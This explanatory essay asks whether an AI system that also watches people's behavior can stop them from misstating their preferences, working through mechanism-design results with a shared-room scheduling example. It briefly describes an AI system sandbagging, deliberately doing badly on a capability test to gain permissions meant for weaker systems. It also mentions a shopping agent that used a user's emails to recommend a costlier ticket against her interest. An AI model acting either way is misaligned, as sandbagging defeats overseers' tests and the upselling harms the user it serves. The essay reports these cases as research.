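# Checking stated preferences against behavior to deter misreporting to AI systems

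## Why would anyone misstate preferences to an AI system, and what could behavior add?

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want and acts on the inference. It can draw on stated preferences, which are what people say they want in words, ratings or votes, and on revealed preferences, which are what their choices suggest they want, given some assumption about how they choose. People who know that their statements will affect an outcome may have a reason to misstate their preferences. Economists have studied that problem for half a century in the field of mechanism design, mostly for auctions, taxes and public projects. The question here is whether a system that also observes behavior can remove the advantage of making a false statement.

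Commercial AI systems already learn from both stated preferences and behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a brief form of stated preference, to the model's training signals. The coding company Cursor relies more on behavior. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor turns users' responses to its model Composer into training signals and ships a new version as often as every five hours. One measure it tracks is whether the model's edit stays in the user's code, which Cursor can observe without asking the user.

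Behavior is useful even when nobody lies. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between the lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them later. An agent given the choices correctly predicted 74 percent of each person's later choices, and one given the instructions predicted 71 percent. Two observed choices were enough for an agent to predict as well as it did from the instructions. The participants earned money if the agent chose well for them, so they had no motive to mislead it, but they found their own preferences hard to put into words. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found only a partial match between the qualities 1,396 people said they wanted in AI responses and the responses they rated highly, so a mismatch between stated preferences and behavior does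 not necessarily mean that anyone lied.

### When a lie pays

If an AI system serves one person and aims only to satisfy her preferences, she has a reason to teach it what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this case as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences, and only the human knows these preferences. A lie that led the robot to choose worse actions would lower her payoff as much as the robot's.

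In one example, a person makes two office supplies, paperclips or staples in any mix, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot assumed she was acting as she would alone, it would conclude that she strongly favors paperclips and make 90 more. Those would be worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, because changing her behavior for the robot gives it a more accurate picture of her preferences.

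*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version of this game. The two sides again have no conflict of interest, but communication is difficult because the assistant sees only the human's actions, which must both earn reward and convey information. Under a standard assumption about computation, no fast algorithm can guarantee the pair more than about 63 percent of the best joint reward in the long run, even though the human isn't lying.

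People have a reason to lie when their aims differ from their listener's. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel captured this in a classic 1982 model, which *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses to test the honesty of language models. A sender knows a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message that nobody can verify and that has no direct effect on payoffs. The receiver then picks an action and wants it as close as possible to ω, while the sender wants it close to ω + b. If the bias b is zero, the sender can reveal ω exactly. If b is positive, the sender would overstate ω to a receiver who believed every message, so a receiver who knows this will discount what she hears.

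In this model, the sender is a person talking to a value learner, and bias can come from the system's owner or anyone else who profits from her answers. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) examines AI agents that buy things on a consumer's behalf. Such an agent needs a description of the buyer to shop well, and a seller would want the same description to work out the highest price she would pay. A buyer who expects her words to reach the seller has a reason to sound poorer or pickier than she is.

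A user can lose out even if she says nothing. In an example from *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a personal agent that knew nothing about the user recommended a $91 economy ticket. When it had access to her data, it found three emails about finance, inferred that she would pay more, and recommended a $601 business-class seat, although the $91 ticket was still available. Nobody had told it to consider her wealth. Observing a user's behavior can therefore give her more reason to hide information if the system does not reliably work for her.

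The second source of bias is conflict between people's preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that when a system's decisions affect more than one person, someone has to decide how to combine conflicting preferences, and each person gains by biasing the result in her favor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already suggested extending their game to groups with competing aims.

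### One quiet room

Four flatmates share one quiet room, available for 40 hours a week, and an AI scheduler divides the hours. Each flatmate tells the scheduler how much she values quiet, from 0 to 1, and receives hours in proportion to her number. Ines truly values quiet at 0.8. The other three, including Ruth, value it at 0.4. If all four are honest, Ines gets 16 hours and the others get 8 each.

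Ruth can raise her share from 8 hours to 15.4 by claiming 1, which reduces Ines's share to 12.3. All four want more hours than they get, so they all have the same reason to claim 1. If they all do, each gets 10 hours. The claims then give the scheduler no information about who values quiet, and Ines, who values it most, loses six hours.

In mechanism design, a person's type is the private fact she knows about herself, here how much she values quiet. Her report is the type she claims to have, true or false. The mechanism is the announced rule that turns reports, and any evidence, into outcomes. A mechanism is truthful, or incentive compatible, if no one can gain by reporting falsely. It is also strategyproof if honesty is best whatever the others do. The proportional split is not truthful, because a person can gain from a false report.

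The revelation principle limits what a more elaborate procedure, such as bidding or several rounds of questions, can add, because any outcome a mechanism can achieve can also be achieved by a truthful one that asks people for their types directly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper to that year's economics prize, sketches the proof. Take any mechanism and suppose that people have settled into their best way of playing it, so that a person of type t sends the message m(t). Now build a second mechanism that asks for her type and responds to the answer t as the first mechanism responded to m(t). She could gain by answering t′ instead only if she could have gained by sending m(t′) in the first mechanism, but m(t) was already her best message. The second mechanism is therefore truthful and yields the same outcomes. The argument assumes that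 every type can send every message, which can fail when messages include evidence that only some types have.

In the flat, the truthful equivalent of the proportional split is a scheduler that gives everybody ten hours whatever they report. That scheduler is useless, but no rule that uses only the four reported numbers can do much better. If two reports would get Ruth different numbers of hours, she will send the one that gets her more, whatever her type. A truthful scheduler that relies only on reports must therefore set each flatmate's hours regardless of her own report.

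### What truthfulness costs when people can only talk

The flat is an unusually bleak case because each flatmate wants more of the same thing, but richer preferences help less than one might expect. Suppose a rule doesn't use chance, at least three outcomes are possible, and people may have any preferences among them. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that either one person dictates the outcome or somebody's best move sometimes depends on what the others do. If such a rule asks people to rank the options and has no dictator, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. Gibbard (1977) extended the result to rules that use lotteries in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. If a lottery rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, it is equivalent to a random draw among rules that each either let only one person affect the outcome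 or limit it to two fixed options.

Payments can remove the incentive to misreport. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a mechanism that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised in the early 1970s for decisions such as whether to build a bridge. Each person reports what the bridge is worth to her, and the community builds it if the reports add up to more than the cost. If it is built, each person pays the cost minus the sum of everyone else's reports. Her own report affects whether the bridge is built but not her fee, so she may as well be honest. The direction of the lie depends on the rule. Without such a fee, she would have understated her interest to save money, whereas Ruth overstated hers to gain hours. However, the fees generally don't add up to the cost. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies a mechanism of this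 family to systems that learn from preferences.

Payments are awkward when people only rate a chatbot's answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. In RLHF, people called labelers compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model toward the answers the labelers prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where labelers want different things and know that their comparisons shape the model. It studies two methods for combining diverse feedback, one that maximizes the labelers' total payoff and one that protects the worst-off labeler, and shows that a labeler can manipulate either.

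The paper's example for the first method has only two labelers and two possible answers, scored on two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Answer A scores ½ on each, while answer B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. The first labeler cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. If both are honest, A's total value is 1 and B's is ¾, so the model learns to give A, and each labeler gets ½. If the first labeler instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, she cancels out the second labeler's preference for it. A's total falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so the model learns to give B. The first labeler then gets ¾ and the second gets 0.

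The damage can be far worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case for the same method in which all labelers but one want answer A. The remaining labeler benefits slightly from answer B, which is also rich in a feature that nobody cares about. She claims to care about that feature as much as the method permits. The others' preferences are mild, well under that maximum, so she outweighs all of them together. The model learns B, and she gets her small benefit while the others lose everything they could have gained. This is a worst case, and the mathematics has no bearing on how many labelers try anything like it.

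Developers could insist on a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers and no further assumptions, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total payoff, or a tenth with ten labelers. The proof turns a voting problem into a training problem so that Gibbard's result applies. For example, a method that always follows one labeler will pick her favorite answer even if her second favorite is worth almost as much to her and is everyone else's first choice. More data does not reduce the loss, because it comes from the incentives. This is again a worst case, and a group whose members largely agree would lose much less.

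To do better, they restrict the problem. Their method estimates how much weight each labeler puts on each feature, then uses the median instead of the sum. A labeler whose weight is already above the median gains nothing by inflating it. If labelers could state their weights directly, honesty would be exactly optimal. Because the method must estimate the weights from noisy comparisons, a small gain from lying can remain, but its upper bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each labeler makes. The guarantee requires that the system can adjust every feature independently of the others. Hours in a room don't meet this condition, because giving Ines another hour takes one away from somebody else.

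Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the gain from exaggeration more bluntly. Under one of their rules, the system settles each choice by a vote that counts which option each person prefers but not how strongly. That works for many decisions, but it would fail in the flat, where each flatmate would vote for her own hours and the schedule should depend only on whose preference is strongest.

### What the walk to the library adds

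Except for the rules that use money, all these rules rely on reports that are as easy to make when false as when true. Behavior can be harder to fake. Suppose a library is twenty minutes' walk from the flat, and the scheduler can see how often each flatmate goes there to find quiet. Ines goes several times a week and Ruth about once a month.

The record might rule out some reports altogether. If the scheduler accepts a claim above 0.7 only from someone who has made at least six visits in the past month, Ruth has too few visits to make the claim that got her fifteen hours.

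The scheduler could also use the record more loosely. Ruth could still claim what she likes, but the scheduler would be more likely to catch her, because it would compare claims with visits and take hours away from anyone whose claim looks inflated. Visits are an imperfect sign of preference, since a flatmate with a bad knee may badly want quiet and still stay at home. Even so, Ruth can no longer be sure that lying will benefit her.

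Ruth might instead start walking to the library because she knows the scheduler counts visits. To back up her lie, she would have to spend forty minutes on each round trip for quiet she does not much want. Ines was going to the library anyway, so she would need no extra effort to build the same record.

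## Which false reports does a record of behavior rule out?

A rule that accepts high claims only from flatmates with six library visits limits which reports Ruth can make. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) built a general model of such cases. A person of type t can send only the reports in a set M(t), which always contains the truth and may contain some falsehoods. If M(t) contained every type, Ruth could say anything, as she could when the scheduler had only her word. She could not lie at all if it contained only t. Economists call the cases in between partial verification, where some false reports are impossible, or certain to fail the check, and others are not.

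For a value learner, M(t) depends on which of a person's choices the system has observed. She can claim any preferences that could have produced those choices, and the record contradicts every other claim. Which preferences could have produced them depends on a rationality model, an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, including the mistakes people make.

### What a few choices leave open

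In a very simple rationality model, each flatmate goes to the library whenever quiet is worth more to her than the effort of the trip, and the same trip takes everyone the same effort. Effort is measured on the 0-to-1 scale that the scheduler uses for the value of quiet. About once a month a friend offers Ruth a lift, which lowers the effort to 0.2, and she goes. On other days she would have to walk, which takes an effort of 0.6, and she stays at home. The value she places on quiet must lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so she can claim anything in that range. Ines walks, so her value must be at least 0.6.

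Under the proportional split, Ruth's best claim is now 0.6. If the others are honest, this claim gets her 10.9 hours, compared with 8 for telling the truth and 15.4 for claiming 1, which the record now rules out. Her gain from lying therefore falls from 7.4 hours to 2.9. To reduce it further, the scheduler needs to observe how she responds to a different option. Another hundred days of declining to walk would not narrow her range, but if she turned down a bus ride that cost 0.45, the range would narrow to between 0.2 and 0.45.

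Most preferences don't fit on a single scale. The economists Sydney Afriat, in 1967, and Hal Varian, in 1982, showed how to test choices without assuming any particular formula for what people like. Their tests start from a list of purchases and the prices at the time. If a person bought one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she showed that she liked the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she showed that she liked the first strictly more, since she could have bought the other and had money left over. An analyst then joins these comparisons into chains. The record fails if a chain leads from a basket back to itself and includes a strict preference, because the person would have to prefer the basket to itself. Varian called the rule against such loops the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

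Suppose Ruth spends $12 a week on films and on hours at a quiet café desk. In the first week a desk hour costs $1 and a film $2, and she buys two hours and five films. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys five hours and two films. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $9. She therefore preferred the first basket in one week and the second in the next. If she always wants more of both goods, no stable preferences can explain both choices.

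Afriat proved that any record without such a loop could have come from someone with stable preferences. Write x_i for the basket she bought at prices p_i. The record passes exactly when one can find a number U_i for each basket, which stands for its utility, and a positive number λ_i, which stands for what an extra dollar was worth to her at the time, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

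U_j ≤ U_i + λ_i (p_i·x_j − p_i·x_i).

The bracket is the extra amount that basket j would have cost her when she bought basket i. If j was cheaper, the bracket is negative and j must have the lower utility. If j was more expensive, j may have the higher utility, up to a limit. A computer can solve these inequalities quickly. There are usually a great many solutions, each describing preferences that fit the record.

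Some records rule out few false reports. Suppose that, at the same prices, Ruth buys ten desk hours and one film in the first week, and one desk hour and ten films in the second. Each basket would have cost $21 in the other week, and she had only $12, so neither purchase shows which basket she prefers, and the record passes the consistency test. If Ruth were then asked what she would buy with $11 when both goods cost $1, she could say ten hours and one film, one hour and ten films, or any split in between without contradicting her purchases. Varian showed how to find the comparisons on which all the preferences that fit a record agree, and there are few of these after two purchases like Ruth's.

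The analyst can rule out more false reports by making stronger assumptions about how people choose. If he assumed that everyone spends a fixed share of their budget on desk time, he would reject this second record, because Ruth spent $10 on desks in one week and $2 in the next. But her choices were perfectly consistent, and she would have failed the test only because the formula was wrong. When a stricter rationality model is mistaken, it also excludes more people who reported honestly.

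Honest people also make mistakes, so in practice the tests need some slack. Afriat proposed measuring the share of her budget a person must have wasted for her choices to be consistent. For Ruth's inconsistent record, that share is a quarter, because she spent $12 when she could have bought a basket she liked at least as much for $9. Varian suggested tolerating about 5 percent. This slack protects people who are merely careless, but it also changes which rules can work.

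### Small lies that add up

Green and Laffont identified the relevant property of M(t), which they called the nested range condition. The condition holds when the relation "can pass as" is transitive: if t can pass as t′, and t′ can pass as t″, then t can pass as t″.

An exact test of choices satisfies the condition. If everyone faces the same decisions and nobody is ever indifferent, Ruth can pass as another type only if that type would have made the same choices she did. Anyone else who can pass as that type would also have made those choices, so they can all pass as one another. A test that tolerates small differences may not satisfy the condition. If the test allows a 5 percent difference, Ruth may be able to pass as a slightly keener person, and that person as someone keener still, but Ruth can't pass as the third person if their choices differ by more than 5 percent.

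The revelation principle relies on the nested range condition. Its proof assumes that a person of type t who answers t′, and so gets the outcome that type t′'s best message m(t′) produced in the original mechanism, could have sent m(t′) herself. Under partial verification, she can answer t′ if it is in M(t), but m(t′) is only certain to be in M(t′). If the condition holds, everything in M(t′) is also in M(t), so she could have sent m(t′) and the proof works. If it fails, answering t′ may get her an outcome she could not have reached in the original mechanism.

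Green and Laffont showed the failure with a three-type example, which *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) sets out in full. In a version set in the flat, a flatmate's need for quiet is low, middle or high, and the scheduler can give her a small allotment of hours, x, or a large one, y. All three types prefer y, but the scheduler should give x to a low type and y to the other two. To protect visitors' privacy, a librarian will confirm only whether a claim is roughly in line with a flatmate's visits. A low type can therefore pass as middle and a middle type as high, but a low type cannot pass as high.

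| True type | Reports she can make | Outcome she should get | Her report if only "high" earns y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low, middle | x | low |
| Middle | middle, high | y | high |
| High | high | y | high |

A truthful rule would have to give y to anyone who reports "middle", since middle types should get y. But low types would then report "middle" and get y too, so no truthful rule can separate low types from middle types. The scheduler can separate them by giving y only to people who report "high". Middle types will then falsely report "high" and get y, while low types can't exaggerate that far and get x, so every flatmate gets what she should.

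*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) describes a pattern in which people can make themselves look slightly better than they are, but not much better. Checks on behavior will often produce this pattern. If a scheduler rejected every claim that differed slightly from the record, it would penalize anyone who had a cold that month, so it accepts small discrepancies and rejects large ones. The nested range condition then fails, and the best rule may be to discount reports to allow for exaggeration.

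### A discount for exaggeration

With the flat's original numbers, the discount can recover the ideal schedule. Suppose a claim passes if it is at most 0.2 above a flatmate's true value. Each flatmate wants more hours, so each adds the full 0.2. Ines claims 1 and the other three claim 0.6. The scheduler subtracts 0.2 from every claim before it divides the hours in proportion, and Ines gets 16 hours while the others get 8 each, just as if everyone had been honest under the original split. (The scale would have to run up to 1.2 if anybody valued quiet at more than 0.8.)

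No truthful rule does nearly as well. Someone whose value is 0.4 can claim 0.6, so a truthful rule cannot give more hours for 0.6 than for 0.4. Someone whose value is 0.6 can claim 0.8, so it cannot give more for 0.8 than for 0.6. A flatmate therefore never gets more hours by reporting a higher value, and requiring the rule to be truthful loses all the benefit of the record.

However, the discount can penalize honesty. If only Ruth tells the truth, the scheduler treats her 0.4 as 0.2, and she gets about four and a half hours instead of eight. Anyone who is scrupulous, or who never learned how the system works, loses out to people who exaggerate as expected. The discount also has to match how much each person can exaggerate, and a flatmate with few or similar choices on record can exaggerate more than one with many varied choices. Subtracting the same 0.2 from everybody would therefore favor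 whoever the scheduler has the least information about.

Good rules of this kind are also hard to find. Zhang and colleagues study a setting where one person reports at a time, and there the revelation principle holds if and only if the reporting relation is transitive. They prove that when the principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, even if there are only two outcomes and everyone agrees which is better, so no known method is fast on every large case. If the designer considers only truthful rules and everyone ranks the outcomes alike, their algorithm quickly finds the best truthful rule that doesn't use chance, but in a case like the flat the best truthful rule may be a poor one.

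Researchers disagree about how often the nested range condition holds in practice. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, worked out what it requires in economic terms and concluded that it may be too restrictive. They also studied rules that need not induce truthful reports, some with compensating payments, and showed that partial verification can make efficient trade between a buyer and a seller possible where unverified reports alone would not. Strausz thinks the condition arises naturally in many practical settings, although he credits Singh and Wittman with natural examples where it fails. Both views can be right, because the condition depends on which misreports are possible. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020), college applicants may hide a bad test score but cannot alter one, and the condition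 holds because hiding one score and then another is the same as hiding both at once. It fails when a check allows small errors, because two errors that are each small enough to pass can add up to one that is too large.

Payments make it even harder to determine which limits on lying preserve the revelation principle. Yu (2011), in *Mechanism design with partial verification and revelation principle*, showed that an earlier answer was wrong and gave a correct one.

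### Getting honest answers back

Strausz argues that the revelation principle only appeared to fail because Green and Laffont's rules choose an outcome but leave the person to decide what evidence to send. If a rule also specifies the evidence she must present to get that outcome, there is always a version of it under which she reports truthfully.

In the three-type example, the scheduler would first ask each flatmate to state her type in words, and she could give any answer. A flatmate who answered "low" would get x. One who answered "middle" or "high" would get y only if the librarian confirmed a claim of "high". A middle type can get that confirmation, so she can admit to being middle and still get y. A low type can't, so answering "middle" wouldn't get her y. The outcomes are the same as before, but nobody has to lie about her type in words.

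This could be an improvement for a value learner. Under the earlier rule, middle and high types both reported "high" to the scheduler. Now they can give different answers, and the scheduler might learn something from the difference. But the incentive to be truthful is weak, because a middle type gets y whether she answers "middle" or "high". She is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and she might no longer be indifferent if she suspected that the scheduler would later use her answer for something else.

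Strausz also shows that a designer sometimes needs the power to refuse a report. Suppose that low types want y, middle and high types want x, and the designer wants to give x to the low types and y to the rest, so that everybody gets the outcome they like less. If the report "middle" leads to x, middle types will make it, and if it leads to y, low types will, so the plan fails either way. If the designer disallows "middle", low types can report only "low" and the others can report only "high", so the plan works. Instead of refusing a report, the designer can discourage it by attaching a penalty that everyone dislikes, which in the flat could be no hours at all.

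Strausz concedes that rules that make an outcome depend on particular evidence may be too coercive for some settings, and cites the right to remain silent. In *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz later examine what a designer loses if she cannot control by contract which evidence people present. For rules that don't use chance, they find that such control has value in general, but has none under certain conditions on the evidence or on people's preferences. When a person can choose which records to show, the system therefore faces a different problem than when it has a full record of her behavior.

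### When people can lie in only one direction

Some traits are easy to hide but impossible to fake. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) gives the example of playing the piano. Someone who can play can perform a sonata or bang on the keys at random, while someone who can't play can only bang on the keys. Performing a sonata therefore proves that a person can play, but banging on the keys doesn't show whether they can.

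Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply this idea to AI agents. The reporter in their model is the AI system, and the designer knows neither what it wants nor what it can do. A capable system can imitate a weak one by doing badly on a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a weak system cannot imitate a capable one. The paper assumes that the ability to imitate is transitive and describes the assumption as "a little stronger but still, we think, reasonable". The assumption makes sense if capabilities work like certificates, which a system can withhold but cannot forge. Under this assumption, Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle. Their truthful mechanism must make the AI obedient as well as honest, because the AI acts after it reports and could understate its abilities, then ignore its instructions.

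Whether such a test helps depends on which systems have a reason to fake. In the paper's sandbagging example, the designer tests an AI system and then decides which actions to permit. The system's aims differ from hers by some bias, and she wants to give less biased systems more freedom. If more capable systems are less biased, she does as well as if she could see capability and bias directly, because the systems she most wants to restrict are too weak to pass the test that would give them more freedom. If more capable systems are more biased, they would underperform to get the permissions meant for weaker systems. The test is then useless, and the designer can do no better than offer every system the same permissions.

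Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the model to continuing relationships, where later permissions can depend on earlier behavior. Tian separates verification, which limits the claims an agent can substantiate, from monitoring, which produces evidence that the designer can use later. A scheduler could use the library record for verification, by refusing a high claim from someone with too few visits, or for monitoring, by accepting the claim but checking her visits before setting next month's hours. Tian proves a revelation principle for the repeated case too, again with one-sided limits on what an agent can claim.

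The direction of faking matters for people too. Ines could pass as someone who hardly cares about quiet by staying at home, whereas Ruth would have to do a lot of walking to pass as Ines. The record is therefore a fairly good guard against overstatement, which is the lie that would benefit a flatmate when the scheduler hands out free hours. If the flatmates were instead splitting the cost of soundproofing, and each paid more the more she said she valued quiet, they would all want to understate how much they valued it. A flatmate could then skip the library for a few weeks, and the scheduler could not tell her record from that of someone who had never minded the noise.

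## What happens when people choose which records to show?

A preference is even easier to hide if the scheduler sees only the records that flatmates hand over. A system that can't observe people directly may still receive their purchase histories, calendars or location logs. Economists call such a record hard evidence if a person can show it or withhold it but cannot forge it. People may show only the records that suit them, but under some conditions withholding a record gains them nothing, because the scheduler can infer what they left out.

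### Why silence can give people away

Suppose the library lets each member download a log of her visits, and the log proves exactly how much she values quiet. Before any logs are shown, the scheduler assigns equal probability to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 as each flatmate's value. It estimates each value from whatever the flatmate shows and divides the 40 hours in proportion to its estimates. If nobody shows anything, it estimates 0.5 for everyone, and each flatmate gets 10 hours.

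Ines, at 0.8, can raise her share to 13.9 hours by showing her log. Anyone else at 0.8 would do the same, so the scheduler can conclude that a silent flatmate is at 0.6 or below, and it lowers its estimate for silence to 0.4. A flatmate at 0.6 now does better to show her log too, which lowers the estimate to 0.3. Ruth, at 0.4, did better by staying silent when the estimate was 0.5, but now she also gains by showing her log. Only someone at 0.2 has no reason to show hers, so the scheduler can infer her value from her silence. The flat therefore gets the ideal schedule without the scheduler having to ask anyone how much she values quiet.

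The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, now called unraveling, in 1981. Ben-Porath and colleagues set out the proof in their survey. It assumes an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing her own behavior and the reader's beliefs fit what people do. The reader must then treat the highest type as the type she is, because otherwise she could prove her type and get more. No lower type can pass as her, so the reader must also treat the second-highest type as the type she is, and so on down to the lowest. The reader therefore assumes the worst that the evidence allows, which Milgrom called having skeptical beliefs. If a flatmate shows only her visits in March, the scheduler assumes that the other months would have made her look less keen.

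It is enough if the log lets a flatmate prove that she values quiet at least as much as she really does. It doesn't have to rule out that she values it more. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives the example of someone with $20, who can prove that she has at least $10 by showing $10 but can never prove that she has no more hidden. If the flatmates were splitting the cost of soundproofing and wanted to seem indifferent to quiet, they would all withhold this kind of evidence, and the scheduler would learn nothing.

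### Who can afford to stay silent

The chain also breaks when a better impression does not lead to a better outcome. Suppose the scheduler gives eight hours to every flatmate whose estimated value is above 0.45 and none to the rest. If nobody shows a log, it estimates 0.5 for everyone and gives them all eight hours. Ines could prove that her value is 0.8, but she would still get eight hours, so she may not bother. Ruth then gets hours that she would not have got if the scheduler had seen her log. In another equilibrium, the scheduler treats silence as a sign of low value, and everyone who can prove a high value does so. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what people expect.

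Some people have nothing to show. Ines may have just moved to town, or she may study in a park that keeps no log. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye analyzed this problem in 1985. Suppose half the people at each value have a log, and the scheduler can't tell whether a silent flatmate is hiding one. Its estimate for silence, v*, must then satisfy

v* = the average value of people who have no log or whose log proves v* or less.

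The equation has exactly one solution, here about 0.43. People at 0.6 and 0.8 show their logs if they have them, while people at 0.2 and 0.4 hide theirs. Ruth gains a little by staying silent. But if Ines has no log, the scheduler puts her at 0.43 like everyone else, and all four get 10 hours.

People without records do worse as records become more common. If nine people in ten had logs, only those at 0.2 would hide them, and the estimate for anyone who showed no log would fall to 0.29. If Ines had no log, she would then get under eight hours, while her three flatmates, who care half as much about quiet as she does, would show their logs and get nearly eleven each.

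Stock markets offer some evidence that managers disclose selectively and that investors notice. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Hyun Song Shin in which managers disclose successes as soon as they can prove them and never disclose failures. Investors therefore mark down a company that stays silent. Shin found that stock prices fit this model better than one in which companies disclose everything.

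The chain can also stop when showing a record has a downside, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose everyone in the flat has a log again, but showing it bothers each flatmate as much as losing 0.15 from her estimate would, perhaps because it also reveals where she spends her evenings. As the estimate for those who stay silent falls, people at 0.8 and then 0.6 still show their logs. Ruth would gain only 0.1 by showing hers, so she keeps it private and accepts an estimate of 0.3.

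All of this requires the scheduler to draw the right inference from a missing log. If it replaced every missing log with the average of 0.5, anyone below average would benefit from hiding hers. Human readers can make a similar mistake. In the laboratory experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more unfavorable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected readers to become more suspicious of omissions, but the readers did not. A developer could make an AI system more skeptical than these readers, but it would also need to account for how many people have no records. Otherwise, it would penalize them for hiding records that don't exist.

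### When rivals hold the records

Flatmates who compete for the same hours have a reason to produce evidence against one another. Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate the value of such conflict with two lawyers arguing over damages. Both know the true figure, but only the defendant's lawyer has evidence, and she can use it to disprove any one wrong figure but not to prove the true one. The plaintiff's lawyer names a figure, and the judge accepts it unless the defendant's lawyer disproves it, in which case he accepts a figure she names instead. The plaintiff's lawyer does best to tell the truth, because the defendant's lawyer would disprove any exaggeration but cannot disprove the true figure.

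In the flat, Ines might have a message in which Ruth offered to swap her quiet hours for a parking space. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, distinguish between lies that someone else can refute, lies that only the liar could refute, and lies that nobody can refute. Their system of payments leaves no equilibrium with the wrong outcome, provided that whenever two situations call for different outcomes, at least one person has different evidence in each. They also assume that everyone involved knows the true situation, which may be true of flatmates but usually isn't true of strangers who share an AI system.

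### Showing everything at once

A limit on how much people can show creates a different problem. Each record rules out some types, which proves that the person's type is in the remaining set. 𝓔(t) is the collection of sets that type t can prove. Her evidence is normal if the intersection of all those sets is also in 𝓔(t), which means she can prove as much as she would by showing all her evidence at once.

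Suppose the scheduler accepts only one record from each person. Ines has a library log and receipts from a quiet café. One flatmate has only a library log, because she borrows films there, and another has only café receipts, because she likes the coffee. Normality fails in this case because Ines can't prove that she has both records. Whichever one she shows, one of her flatmates could have shown the same kind.

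When normality holds, so does a version of the revelation principle. Any outcome that some rule can achieve can also be achieved by a rule under which people report their types truthfully and hand over all their evidence. As Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) explain in *Score-based mechanisms*, the proof relies on normality making the relation "can pass as" transitive. If passing as type t′ requires showing everything t′ has, anyone who can pass as t′ can also show any part of that evidence. Asking for all the evidence also makes lying as hard as possible. The designer still needs an unattractive outcome for anyone who claims to be a type without producing that type's evidence.

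If people can't show everything, the designer can ask for a record at random. Suppose the scheduler wants to give four extra hours to a flatmate with both a library log and café receipts. When someone claims to have both, it tosses a coin to decide which one to see. She gains four hours if she produces it and loses eight if she doesn't. Ines has both, so she can always produce it. A flatmate with only one would succeed half the time and lose two hours on average, so she has no reason to claim both. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein discovered that random requests could help. Ben-Porath and colleagues caution that the large penalties such schemes can involve would be unnatural in many settings.

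A custom about which record to show can also make a single record more informative. Suppose each flatmate can show just one month of her log. If she can pick any busy month, the scheduler learns only that she had at least one busy month. If the custom is to show the most recent busy month, a flatmate who shows March at the end of May also reveals that she made few visits in April and May. She has no reason to show an older month, because it would make her look less keen.

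### Does the scheduler need to commit to a rule?

Mechanism design usually assumes that the designer can commit to a rule, meaning that she announces it and follows it even if she would prefer a different response after seeing the reports. This might be difficult for a value learner. If developers retrain it every few hours, as Cursor does with Composer, people may doubt that it will still follow last week's rule. But when people have hard evidence, the designer can sometimes do just as well without commitment.

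*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) compares a designer who fixes the reward for each possible disclosure in advance with one who chooses the reward after seeing what is disclosed. The person with the evidence wants the highest possible reward, whatever the evidence shows. The two designers get the same outcome if the evidence meets certain conditions and people show the truth when they have nothing to gain by hiding it.

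*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to problems in which several people compete for something. The flat where half the people have logs illustrates the reasoning. The scheduler already knows the value of anyone who shows a log, so a promise can't improve its decision about her. It would do better by giving more hours to silent flatmates whose value is above 0.43, but they are silent because they have no log, and a promise won't create one. It would also do better by giving fewer hours to Ruth, who is hiding a log that proves her value is 0.4. But to persuade her to show it, the scheduler would have to promise her at least as many hours as she gets by staying silent, so it couldn't use the log to give her fewer.

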